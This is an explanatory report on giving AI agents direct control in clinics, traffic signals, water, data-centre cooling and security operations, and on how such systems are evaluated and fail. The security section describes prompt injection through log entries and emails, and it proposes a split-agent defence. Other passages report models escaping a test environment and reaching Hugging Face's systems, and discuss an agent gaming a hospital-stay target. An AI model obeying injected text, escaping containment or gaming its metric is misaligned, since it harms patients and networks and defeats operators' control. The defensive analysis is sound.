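On 5 October, Utah announced three more pilots, as well as agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test further tools. One of the new companies, August AI, will also renew prescriptions. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state used what it learned from the first pilot to design this one. Outside evaluators will vet the new pilot, which will have better access to health records and a new formula for rating the risk of each type of prescription. August AI's software will also screen patients for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The company will need written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, so reaching a set number of patients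 won't be enough.

Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans at first. Nolla Health's app goes further than Doctronic's because it chooses a new treatment instead of continuing one that a doctor selected. It examines a scan of the patient's face and prescribes one of eight acne creams and gels. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, in weekly batches. After that, they review at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

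Even with no serious errors in a hundred patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%. That may be tolerable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would not be for blood thinners. Nolla also met the medical board before launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. These steps address two of the main complaints about the first pilot.

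### Beds, operating theatres and staff

AI can also affect patients by helping to decide who gets a bed, when an operation starts or how many nurses work a shift, even if it makes no decisions about treatment. A randomised trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, published in 2021, tested a model that predicted how long operations would take. Its predictions were more accurate than those from the usual scheduling method, and patients waited less before surgery. The model only supplied a forecast, whereas an agent that rescheduled operations itself would also have to choose whose operation to delay when one overran.

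Such an agent would need a target, and a target that looks reasonable can reward worse care. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to shorten the average stay, and 100 patients stay five days each. The agent sends 20 of them home a day early, but two become seriously ill and return for four days each. The hospital now counts 102 stays over 488 days, so its average has improved to about 4.8 days. Counting readmissions and deaths alongside length of stay would expose the problem.

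Averages can also hide harm to one group. In 2019, researchers examined a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program gave Black patients lower priority. An agent that fills clinic slots could cause similar harm if it double-booked the patients it expected to miss appointments. People without reliable transport would share slots more often and wait longer when they arrived.

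These agents need a different kind of trial because patients compete for the same beds. If an agent finds a bed sooner for one patient, someone in the comparison group may wait longer, which will make the agent look better than it is. A hospital can avoid this by randomising whole weeks, with the agent managing beds in some weeks and the usual bed managers doing so in others. It would also need to leave a gap at each changeover, since a ward that the agent filled on Sunday is still full when the managers take over on Monday.

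## The record of AI in traffic, water, energy and buildings

Cities usually judge an AI system by comparing traffic or energy use before and after they install it, and seldom by a controlled trial like those used to test drugs. The before-and-after results are mostly encouraging, but nearly all concern speed and cost, and many come from the company that built the system.

### Traffic signals that an AI controls

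One of the best-documented cases is Surtrac, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University put in charge of nine Pittsburgh intersections in June 2012. Smith, Barlow and colleagues explain in *SURTRAC* (2013) that a computer at each intersection uses cameras to detect approaching vehicles and groups them into queues and platoons. It then works out the order of green lights that would get them all through with the least delay. It sends neighbouring intersections a forecast of the traffic heading towards them, and can revise its plan every second.

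Surtrac acts without approval but within fixed limits. The ordinary signal controller still enforces minimum and maximum green times and the changeover between greens. If sensors or the network fail for long, Surtrac can fall back on default green times. The controller also keeps its old settings so that the intersection can easily return to them.

The developers measured the effect by driving the 12 busiest routes through the area with a GPS app, in March under the old timing plans and in June under Surtrac. Average travel time fell by 26% and average waiting time by 41%. Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, so lighter traffic doesn't explain the improvement. However, the developers made only three or four runs at each time of day under each system. One intersection had also gained cameras and a link to its neighbours, which might have improved traffic under other kinds of control too.

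In the morning, late afternoon and evening, four of the 12 routes got worse on at least one measure. The overall average still improved, because most routes got better and busier routes counted for more.

*Operational performance evaluation of adaptive traffic control systems* (Khattak et al., 2020) later compared traffic at 23 Pittsburgh intersections with Surtrac on and off. If the on and off periods were close together, this is a better test than comparing March with June. With Surtrac on, cars stopped less often and westbound journeys were faster in both rush hours, but midday speeds fell on one of the two main streets.

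City Brain, a platform from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, controls signals on a larger scale. Police in Hangzhou let it directly change 24 traffic lights downtown and 104 in Xiaoshan District, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that average speeds rose by 15.3% on roads with 128 such intersections. Alibaba Cloud's own page, *City Brain*, gives a similar figure for Xiaoshan.

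The most widely repeated result is that Hangzhou fell from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities. CNN (2019) reported that Alibaba credited City Brain, which by then coordinated more than 1,000 traffic signals. But a city's rank also depends on traffic in other cities, and a new metro line or limits on car use could have the same effect. Alibaba also said that fire engines and ambulances reached emergencies in half the time, which would be a more important benefit than faster commuting. *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, a case study by Guo and Leong, also found markedly shorter emergency response times, along with continuing problems with data governance and public trust.

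More recently, Beijing began using a large AI model to control traffic signals. In July, Beijing Daily called this the city's first use of such a model for that purpose. Its article *AI traffic lights go live at 19 Beijing junctions* (2026) describes a system that can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and adds 1 to 15 seconds of green when a junction is congested. At 13 of the junctions, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%.

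One of two automated systems tried in the Tees Valley, in north-east England, is a digital twin of the road network that detects disruption and changes the signals in response. Its supplier, Aimsun, describes it as running with "no human involvement" in *Award-winning Digital Twin Cuts Delays and Improves Bus Reliability for Tees Valley* (2025). Highways News reports a 13.7% reduction in delays over six months in *Tees Valley AI traffic twin helping to reduce delays*. The trials covered the summer, when school holidays reduce traffic, so a fair baseline would have to come from the same months of another year.

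The second system adjusts signals at 57 coordinated sites. Tees Valley Combined Authority's *More Than Six Months Of Waits Slashed On Tees Valley Roads* (2026) reports that the system saved 5,000 hours of travel in a year at six monitored sites and halved waits at some congested spots. That is about 2.3 hours a day at each site, or an average of less than half a second per vehicle if a site handled 20,000 vehicles a day. Some drivers may have saved much more. The results may not apply to the other 51 sites.

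### Traffic signals that an AI gives advice on

Google's Project Green Light suggests changes to traffic signal timing, such as taking a few seconds off a red light, and city engineers decide whether to make them. It uses Google Maps data to infer how each signal is timed and where cars repeatedly stop. In Vancouver, which joined in July 2026, Google has no connection to the signals and doesn't receive the city's timing plans, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

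Boston had used Google's recommendations at 114 intersections by May 2025, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). The city worked with INRIX, a traffic-data company, to evaluate the results. In the pilot's second phase, delays at newly retimed intersections fell by 13.5% on average and unnecessary stops by 20%, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. Outsiders do not always evaluate the results. Daily Hive describes Google itself measuring whether its recommendations have worked.

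Even a reliable evaluation of Green Light would be weak evidence for letting it control signals, because engineers decide which of its recommendations to use. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that engineers in Manchester often ignored the recommendations because they had timed the signals to favour buses or to keep drivers out of residential areas. Seattle tried one change and reversed it because it brought no net benefit. Google had also chosen test intersections without complications such as bus lanes or busy pedestrian crossings, which an agent directly controlling a whole city's signals would have to handle.

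The size of the improvement also depends on how bad the old timing was. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that he gives little weight to his own system's results for this reason. The system reduced stops by as much as 30% in Birmingham, Michigan, but the town's signals had run on fixed schedules based on old traffic counts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) finds a similar weakness in research on learned controllers, which often compares them mainly with fixed timing rather than with modern systems that already adapt to traffic.

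Fixed or simple timing is still a realistic baseline for many places. Only 4% to 5% of American signals are adaptive, according to Aleksandar Stevanovic of the University of Pittsburgh, whom Scientific American also interviewed. Comparing the AI with the old schedule can therefore show a city what it would gain by buying the AI. To find out whether it needs the AI, the city would also need to have an engineer update the old schedule and measure the improvement.

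### Water and electricity

In energy and water, AI supports maintenance, monitoring, demand forecasting and operational decisions, according to RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*. Much of this is advice, such as a prediction of which pump will fail next. CISA and its partners say that some of the small models in local controllers also help to balance loads, which is closer to direct control.

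An AI that gives advice can end up controlling equipment without anyone formally deciding to give it more authority. Suppose a water company uses an AI to forecast demand, and later lets its scheduling software start the pumps according to that forecast. If the AI predicts low demand one morning, the pumps stay off. The AI still only forecasts demand, but its errors now affect how much water is in the tank.

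A forecast's average accuracy can be a poor guide to safety. A forecast that is wrong by 2% on 364 days and by 40% on the hottest day of the year has an average error of only 2.1%. Dai and colleagues argue more generally that average performance means little where rare conditions cause most of the harm. CISA and its partners also warn of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the data it receives diverges from its training data. In a water network, a new housing estate or a factory closure could cause drift.

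Savings are hard to measure too. If a company's electricity bill falls by 10% after an AI starts scheduling its pumps, the cause might be a wet summer or cheaper power. A fairer method is to compare the bill with what the old schedule would have cost on the same days, with the same demand and prices. The company should also check how much water stayed in reserve, since running the tanks lower can save money.

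### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google's data-centre cooling is an unusually well-described case of an AI moving from advice to direct control. From 2016, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind recommended settings for fans and other cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review (2018) put the savings at around 40% of the energy used for cooling. Operators found the recommendations too much effort to carry out and asked whether the AI could achieve similar savings without their involvement.

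In 2018, Google gave the AI control of cooling at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The AI, which runs in the cloud, receives readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use.
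3. The AI rules out settings in which it has low confidence, and any that break the operators' list of safety limits. It chooses the remaining option that should use the least energy.
4. The control system at the data centre checks that choice against its own limits before applying it.

The second check runs on site, so a fault in the cloud software would not disable it. If the AI still breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the cooling then returns to conventional rules. The software makes the switch gradually to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. Like Simplex, the design keeps a simpler controller ready to take over, but Gamble and Gao describe engineering safeguards, not a mathematical proof.

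Compared with the period before AI control, Google measured a 12% drop in electricity use per unit of cooling at launch and a drop of about 30% nine months later. Part of the improvement came from the AI using cold winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which surprised the operators. Google gave up some savings for safety by keeping the AI within a narrow range of settings.

These are Google's own figures, and nine months doesn't cover every season. Savings were 40% when the AI advised people and 30% when it had direct control, but this doesn't show that people got better results, because the data centres and limits may have differed.

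Google and DeepMind later tried the approach outside Google's own data centres. In 2022 they reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two commercial sites, conducted with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. Results from a company's own buildings may therefore overstate what other owners can expect, although the equipment and baselines also differed.

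Cooling is well suited to direct control by AI because one company owns the equipment, sensors measure most of what matters, and operators can return to conventional rules. Operators of a city's traffic agent can also return to conventional rules, but the agent can't measure everything that matters to pedestrians or predict every driver's route.

### Safety and use of the fallback

Few of the traffic evaluations counted crashes, partly because crashes are too rare to measure reliably in a short pilot. In an evaluation of an adaptive signal system in Illinois, fatal and injury crashes involving more than one vehicle fell by about a third, but the difference was not statistically significant. Suppose a road has 30 such crashes in one year and 20 in the next. Even if the underlying risk stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

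In the Illinois evaluation, journeys in the main directions became slower, which shows that speed and safety need not improve together. An evaluator who can't wait years for crash data could count events that often precede crashes, such as hard braking, red-light running and pedestrians crossing against the signal. These are imperfect substitutes for crashes, but each happens often enough to show a change within months.

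Data on how often the safeguards were used is also missing. Smith and colleagues explain how Surtrac falls back on default timings, but not how often it did so during the pilot. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but don't say how often any of them intervened. Without those counts, people outside the operator can't tell whether the AI stayed within its limits or the safeguards frequently had to correct it.

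The timing of these interventions also matters. Suppose an agent runs a pumping station for a year, except for 200 hours of storms when operators take over. The company could truthfully report 8,560 hours without an accident, but the agent would have no record in storms. For the record to be useful, the company would need to publish when the agent was in control, who or what took over and why, and the conditions at the time.

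### When a gain moves the problem elsewhere

An AI can improve the figure it optimizes by making things worse for people or places that the figure leaves out. Suppose that each hour a new timing plan saves 1,000 drivers on a main road 10 seconds each and delays 100 drivers on a side street by a minute each. The average driver saves 3.6 seconds, so the plan looks like a success. If evaluators time only the main road, they will report a saving of 10 seconds and miss the delay on the side street.

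If the wait on the side street grows, some drivers will cut through a residential area where there are no detectors. Faster main roads may also attract new traffic, since people accept longer commutes when driving is quicker. Scientific American raises this possibility as a reason to doubt that fewer stops will reduce emissions in the long run. Settling the question would take more than a few months of data, and evaluators would need to count vehicles as well as time them.

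Similar shifts can happen in other services.

| Reported gain | Where the problem could move | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter journeys on a main road | Side streets and nearby residential roads | Delay on every approach; traffic counts on parallel streets |
| Fewer stops for cars | People on foot and bus passengers | Waiting time at crossings; delay per person instead of per vehicle |
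| Cheaper pumping | Homes at the far end of the water network | Pressure at the highest homes; age of the water |
| Less electricity for cooling | Servers whose own fans have to work harder | Energy use of the whole site; server temperatures |
| Lower electricity demand at the evening peak | A new peak later, when many buildings switch back on together | Load on the local grid throughout the night |

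Pittsburgh's later changes show why evaluations need to measure effects on pedestrians separately. The Surtrac pilot measured only vehicles, and its developers planned to improve service for pedestrians. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes an upgrade that the city requested, which would give people significantly more time to cross.

### The missing inventory

The available results come from places that chose to publish them. RAND Europe, a research institute, reports that there is limited information on where and how AI is used in the UK's critical infrastructure, and that little is known about how dependent organisations have become on it or whether they could recover if it failed. The evidence is scattered across sectors, and no method for tracking these risks is widely used.

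Without an inventory, even a good count of accidents would be hard to interpret. Ten failures among AI-controlled pumping stations would be alarming if there were 20 such stations, but much less so if there were 20,000. Regulators would also struggle to notice if many utilities relied on the same supplier. A utility might not have a complete list of its own AI systems, since a supplier could add a learned model to existing software in an update.

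RAND Europe is developing a monitoring framework with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. It will cover how exposed organisations are to AI, what makes them fragile and how well they have prepared. The researchers are studying energy and water in detail, with further work on food and telecommunications.

To measure dependence on AI, a useful inventory would record where each agent is installed, its authority level and the last time staff ran the service without it. Two water companies might use the same pump-scheduling agent, but one might run its stations manually one day a month while the other has not done so for years. CISA and its partners warn that operators can lose the skills they need to run equipment without AI.

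## AI agents in security operations: speed and the cost of wrong actions

Security teams face opponents who also use AI agents, which gives them a reason to let their own agents act alone that traffic departments and clinics mostly lack. An engineer can take ten minutes to approve a new signal timing plan for a jammed road, but an intruder can use ten minutes to reach more machines. But acting on a false alarm also does damage, and on most networks false alarms far outnumber attacks.

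### From alert to repair

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches the network for attacks. Its work has four steps, which for ransomware on a hospital computer might go like this:

1. Detect: software notices that a computer in the billing office is rewriting hundreds of files a minute and raises an alert.
2. Investigate: an analyst checks who logged in, which program is running and whether other machines show the same signs, then decides whether the attack is real. The quick first pass is called triage.
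3. Contain: the team disconnects the computer and locks the account the attacker used.
4. Repair: staff restore the files from a backup and patch the flaw that let the attacker in.

Software has long detected threats without human help, but people struggle to keep up with the alerts it produces. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, put the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a small fraction come from real attacks. At first, language models mostly helped analysts understand what they were looking at. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a study of 45 analysts at one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They mainly used it to make sense of commands and gather context, and made the high-stakes decisions themselves.

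Newer agents can search the logs themselves. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes several language models that work together on an investigation, though not fully autonomously. Agents have also found and patched software flaws without human help, at least in competitions. Published evidence of agents containing attacks on live networks by themselves is much scarcer.

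The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* says that AI could run agreed responses to several incidents at once, but should act alone only where the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. In uncertain cases, it should propose a response for a person to review. A person should also approve any recovery step that can't be undone, such as rolling back data.

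### What waiting for approval costs

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers were using ARTEX, an open-source platform built to test a network's defences by attacking them. ARTEX connects to outside language models, which plan and carry out the attack with little human input. Its targets since August have included energy and health care organisations, and some intrusions went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours", according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. An intruder with privileged access has an administrator's powers and may be able to switch off the defences.

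Three hours is the fastest case, not the average, according to International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*, but many organisations had counted on having days, or at least many hours. Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a ransomware attack in which AI agents did about two weeks of human work in under ten hours.

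If an intruder needs three hours and an analyst takes one to approve a response, the approval uses a third of the time available. These attacks tend to be noisy. They can generate heavy traffic and set off alarms, but their speed makes it hard for staff to respond, according to UA.News' *FBI: Artex AI tool could breach systems in under three hours*. Better detection would not help much if the alarm goes off after 20 minutes and nobody acts on it until the fourth hour. The delay is then in investigation and containment, which an agent could do in seconds. An agent could also handle many incidents at once, which matters because ARTEX lets people with little skill attack many targets at the same time.

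Besides responding faster, organizations can fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit. UA.News adds that the South Korean financial institutions hit by ARTEX users lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. At the security company Barracuda, attackers used unrevoked credentials for a former supplier's service. Fixing these weaknesses would have made the attacks harder without giving an agent any authority.

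The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote in July that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, and advised organisations to extend agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. It was responding to an OpenAI test run without some of the company's usual safeguards, which OpenAI had deliberately left off. Models looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An agent that can trace an intruder through a network has much the same skills as those models, so a defensive agent that exceeds its limits could do a lot of harm.

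### Why most alarms are false

Imagine a hospital network that records a million events a day, such as logins, file changes and connections, and that 10 of them belong to attacks. The detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else. On an average day it produces:

- 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about 1% of the alarms indicate real attacks, because attacks are rare. An agent that isolated a computer after every alarm would disconnect about 100 uninfected computers for each infected one. If the hospital had 5,000 computers and each alarm concerned a different one, a fifth of them would lose their connection every day.

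Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change this ratio. The false-alarm rate matters far more because it applies to nearly a million events, and it would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.001% for half the alarms to be real. False alarms from ordinary office work caused the same problem for the trained agents in the Swedish cyber range.

### How much a second check helps

One remedy is to have an agent examine each alarm before any response. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models in this role on alerts from two datasets, with 55 real attacks and 80 false alarms in total. GPT-5 recognised all 80 false alarms but missed three attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one attack but mistook seven false alarms for attacks. Both models have since had several successors.

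Scores like these look better than they would in a hospital, because attacks made up a far larger share of the alerts in the tests. In the larger dataset half the alerts were real, so when Claude treated an alert as an attack, it was right 93% of the time. If it did equally well on the hospital's alarms, it would pass on about 80 false alarms and 10 real ones a day, so only 11% of the alarms it passed on would be attacks. GPT-5 made no errors on 80 false alarms, but that result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.7%, which would mean passing on about 37 false alarms a day at the hospital.

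A second check also adds little if the same things mislead it. A detector can mistake a nightly backup that rewrites thousands of files for ransomware, and a language model that is given only the file activity will probably make the same mistake. The model needs different evidence, such as the backup schedule. Wei and colleagues' system, CORTEX, gathers this kind of evidence by dividing the work among agents. One studies the sequence of events, others query outside systems, and another weighs the findings. CORTEX produced substantially fewer false positives than single agents did, though several of its developers work for the company Fluency Security.

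In practice an agent has to find the evidence as well as judge it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that one earlier benchmark gives the model a selected recording of network traffic with each alert. It introduces a harder test, in which the agent starts from a single alert and searches a live log system. It also calls the question of how agents can do reliable first-line triage "largely underexplored". A randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot reported gains in both speed and accuracy, but the survey of alert screening cautions that Microsoft evaluated its own product and that the trial was unblinded.

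### Reversible isolation in a hospital

Suppose the hospital's second check correctly identifies 95% of false alarms and 95% of real ones, which would put it between the two models. Suppose also that a fifth of the computers are clinical, the alarms are spread evenly, and staff take two hours to reconnect a machine the agent isolated by mistake. The table compares three policies on an average day.

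| Policy | Innocent computers isolated | Of these, clinical | Computer-hours lost | Real attacks contained at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate after every alarm | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 9.9 |
| Isolate only after a second check | 50 | 10 | 100 | 9.4 |
| Second check, then isolate office computers for 30 minutes; ask before touching clinical ones | 40 | 0 | 20 | 7.5 |

The second check removes most of the harm, but about five in six of the remaining isolations are mistakes. The time limit and the exemption for clinical machines limit the harm from those mistakes. However, about two real attacks a day on clinical machines then have to wait for an analyst, who must also confirm infections on office computers before those computers reconnect. This is feasible with 59 alarms a day, or one every 24 minutes, whereas without the second check there would be one every minute and a half.

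Whether an agent should act on an alarm that is probably false depends on the costs on each side. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, isolating the computer immediately is worthwhile when:

harm prevented ÷ harm caused > (1 − p) ÷ p

The harm prevented is the damage an infection would do while the agent waited for approval, and the harm caused is the disruption from isolating an uninfected machine. Without a second check, p is about 1%, so the harm prevented must be about 100 times the harm caused, but with the check p rises to about 16% and five times is enough. For a computer that prints appointment letters, stopping ransomware an hour earlier could easily justify isolation. It might not for a server that sends test results to intensive care, because isolating it by mistake could injure a patient.

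Attacks may also be much rarer than ten a day. With only one a day, fewer than 2% of the alarms that passed the second check would be real, and the required ratio would rise to more than 50. A hospital therefore needs to estimate its own attack rate before setting these limits. An agent that performs well at a heavily attacked bank may cause mostly needless disruption elsewhere.

### Agents that find and repair flaws

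Isolating a computer doesn't remove the flaw that let the attacker in. In 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours trying to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

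Those totals combine the work of all seven systems, so anyone who used just one would get less. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that most of the difference in scores came from how well the systems kept running. The winner stayed active throughout. Two rivals became less active early on, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space, and another stopped for good when its main scheduling computer ran out of memory. A hospital would need to plan for failures like these, because if an agent crashed during an attack, the staff on duty would have to defend the network without it.

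Accuracy also varied. Most teams' patches were correct more than 75% of the time, but two teams' patches were correct only 32% and 23% of the time, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that a patch can stop a crash and pass the software's tests and still be wrong, which is why the organisers checked patches by hand afterwards. For example, a patch might stop a crash by rejecting every scan in a certain format. If the tests didn't include that format, nobody would notice the error until a radiologist tried to open such a scan.

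By 2026 AI was finding software flaws much faster than people could deal with them. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws and write attacks that exploit them. By 2 November Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings in open-source software, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The article draws on VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted nearly 12,000 new findings since early September but only 15 more fixes.

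The comparison is too harsh. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which developers have released a fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the lower figure covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws to developers, who could not fix those they had not been told about. They have released fixes for about 12% of the reported flaws. That is still a large gap, although some of the reports were only days old.

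Much of the delay comes from checking whether the findings are real and important. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. But 3,225 reports went to developers without that check, and developers may judge importance differently. VulnCheck reports that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. As with hospital alarms, people must sort the true reports from the false, but here they are often volunteers. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

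Companies that search their own code can fix flaws faster. HotHardware reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Mozilla's engineers know the code and decide when to release a fix, while an open-source developer may first have to work through a stranger's report.

### Patching equipment that cannot stop

Releasing a patch protects only those who install it, and it can put everyone else at greater risk. Google has warned that attackers use AI to study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes and build an attack that exploits it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. As agents produce patches faster, attackers get more updates to study, and anyone who can't install them promptly is at greater risk.

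Installing a patch on an office computer is routine. The computer restarts overnight, and if something breaks, the user borrows another one while a technician restores the old version. A controller at a power station may have no spare, and restarting it could leave a pump or burner without control, so operators may have to wait months for a planned shutdown before patching it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that infrastructure operators often run highly customised equipment and struggle to test patches on it, if they can patch it at all.

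The same small failure rate therefore has very different consequences for office laptops and for a power station's controller. If one patch in 500 stops a device from working, a company that patches 1,000 laptops will have to repair about two. A power station that installs 50 patches a year on a controller it can't run without has about a 10% chance each year that a patch will shut it down. Hurried patching is a risk outside plants too. The US Director of National Intelligence attributed a run of outages in November 2026 to organisations patching and upgrading old systems.

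Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, a maker of power-generation equipment, describes the mismatch in POWER Magazine as "minutes to exploit, months to recover". He expects many suppliers to secure only current and future versions of their products, leaving some older equipment without patches. Where operators can't patch, he recommends other protections, such as firewalls and dividing the network into sections that an intruder can't easily move between.

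An agent could help protect a vulnerable pump controller without changing it, by blocking all traffic except from the operators' screens. The block takes seconds to apply or undo, but operators would be unable to monitor the pump if the agent's list of screens was incomplete. The patch can wait until engineers have tried it on identical equipment and the plant has stopped for maintenance.

Organisations have been slow to adopt AI agents even for finding security flaws. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive in May that it had agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations. Some operators didn't understand how the system would work in their environment, and others couldn't get permission to use it. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, has had more success working with the US health department on medical devices.

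### Agents that read what attackers write

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the data it examines as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but nothing in the design guarantees that a model always will. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, and security agents are unusually exposed to it because attackers write much of the text these agents read. An attacker can address the agent in a suspicious email, or even in a failed login, because the log records whatever the attacker typed as a username.

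If the agent followed such a sentence, it might close an alert as harmless and leave the intruder alone. Or it might isolate a healthy server, causing an outage without the attacker having to break into that server. An attacker can also cause an outage with false evidence alone, by making a healthy machine look infected. Older automated defences can be fooled by false evidence too, but they follow fixed rules, which text in a log entry can't change.

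One way to limit the damage is to split the agent in two. A model with no access to controls reads the hostile text and can return only one of three answers: malicious, harmless or unsure. A separate program, which never sees the text, uses the answer to select an action. An injected instruction could still cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't trigger an action that the program doesn't allow.

If a second language model checks the first by reading the same log entry, both are exposed to any instructions an intruder has put in it, so their agreement may mean little. A better check would include evidence that the intruder can't easily fake, such as a network switch's count of how much data a computer has sent.

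## What investigated outages show about how such systems fail

Attackers can turn a security agent against the network it defends, but in three of the best-documented outages of recent years, a company's own software did the damage without any attacker. Each company then published an account of how it happened. These accounts show how safeguards that each seemed adequate can fail together in live service, which pilots and simulations rarely reveal. The software in all three cases was ordinary automation that followed fixed rules. Failures of AI agents have mostly been smaller so far, and there is less public evidence about them.

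### Three failures of ordinary automation

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks from the moment a computer starts. An error there can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly updates Falcon with files that describe new kinds of attack, and on 19 July 2024 it sent one of these files to millions of computers at once.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a type of file introduced that February, which had 21 fields, and the software on each computer, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The July file was the first to use the 21st field. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its data and crashed the computer.

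Nobody had noticed the mismatch for five months because every earlier file had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts anything. The new file type had passed a stress test, 12 automated test cases and several live releases, but none of these involved a file that used all 21 fields. The program that checked files before release didn't catch the mismatch either, because it was also based on the assumption that Falcon would receive 21 values.

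The file sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Technicians had to repair each one by hand. The main source on how the outage affected hospitals is *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* by Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), who were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including access to scans, health records and fetal monitoring. Most of the hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The scans couldn't detect whether staff worked around the problem or whether any patient was harmed.

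A check that the 21st value existed would have prevented the crash, and a staged release would have limited it. Computers crashed soon after they received the file, so if CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of them first, it would have found the fault after about 80,000 crashes instead of 8 million. The company has since added both safeguards and lets customers choose when they receive these files.

The second outage began with automation that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, allowed to edit network addresses without approval. Other computers find AWS's DynamoDB database service by looking up its address in a directory. One program regularly writes a new plan for which addresses the directory should list. Three copies of a second program, in separate groups of data centres, put the plans into effect, so that the work continues if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*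 describes what happened on the night of 19 October 2025:

1. One copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Another copy put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The first copy, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other copy cleaned up outdated plans, including the one now in use. This deleted every address for the database service in that region.

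The system should have checked again at the moment of writing, because its first check was out of date by then. The deletion also left the system unable to make further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

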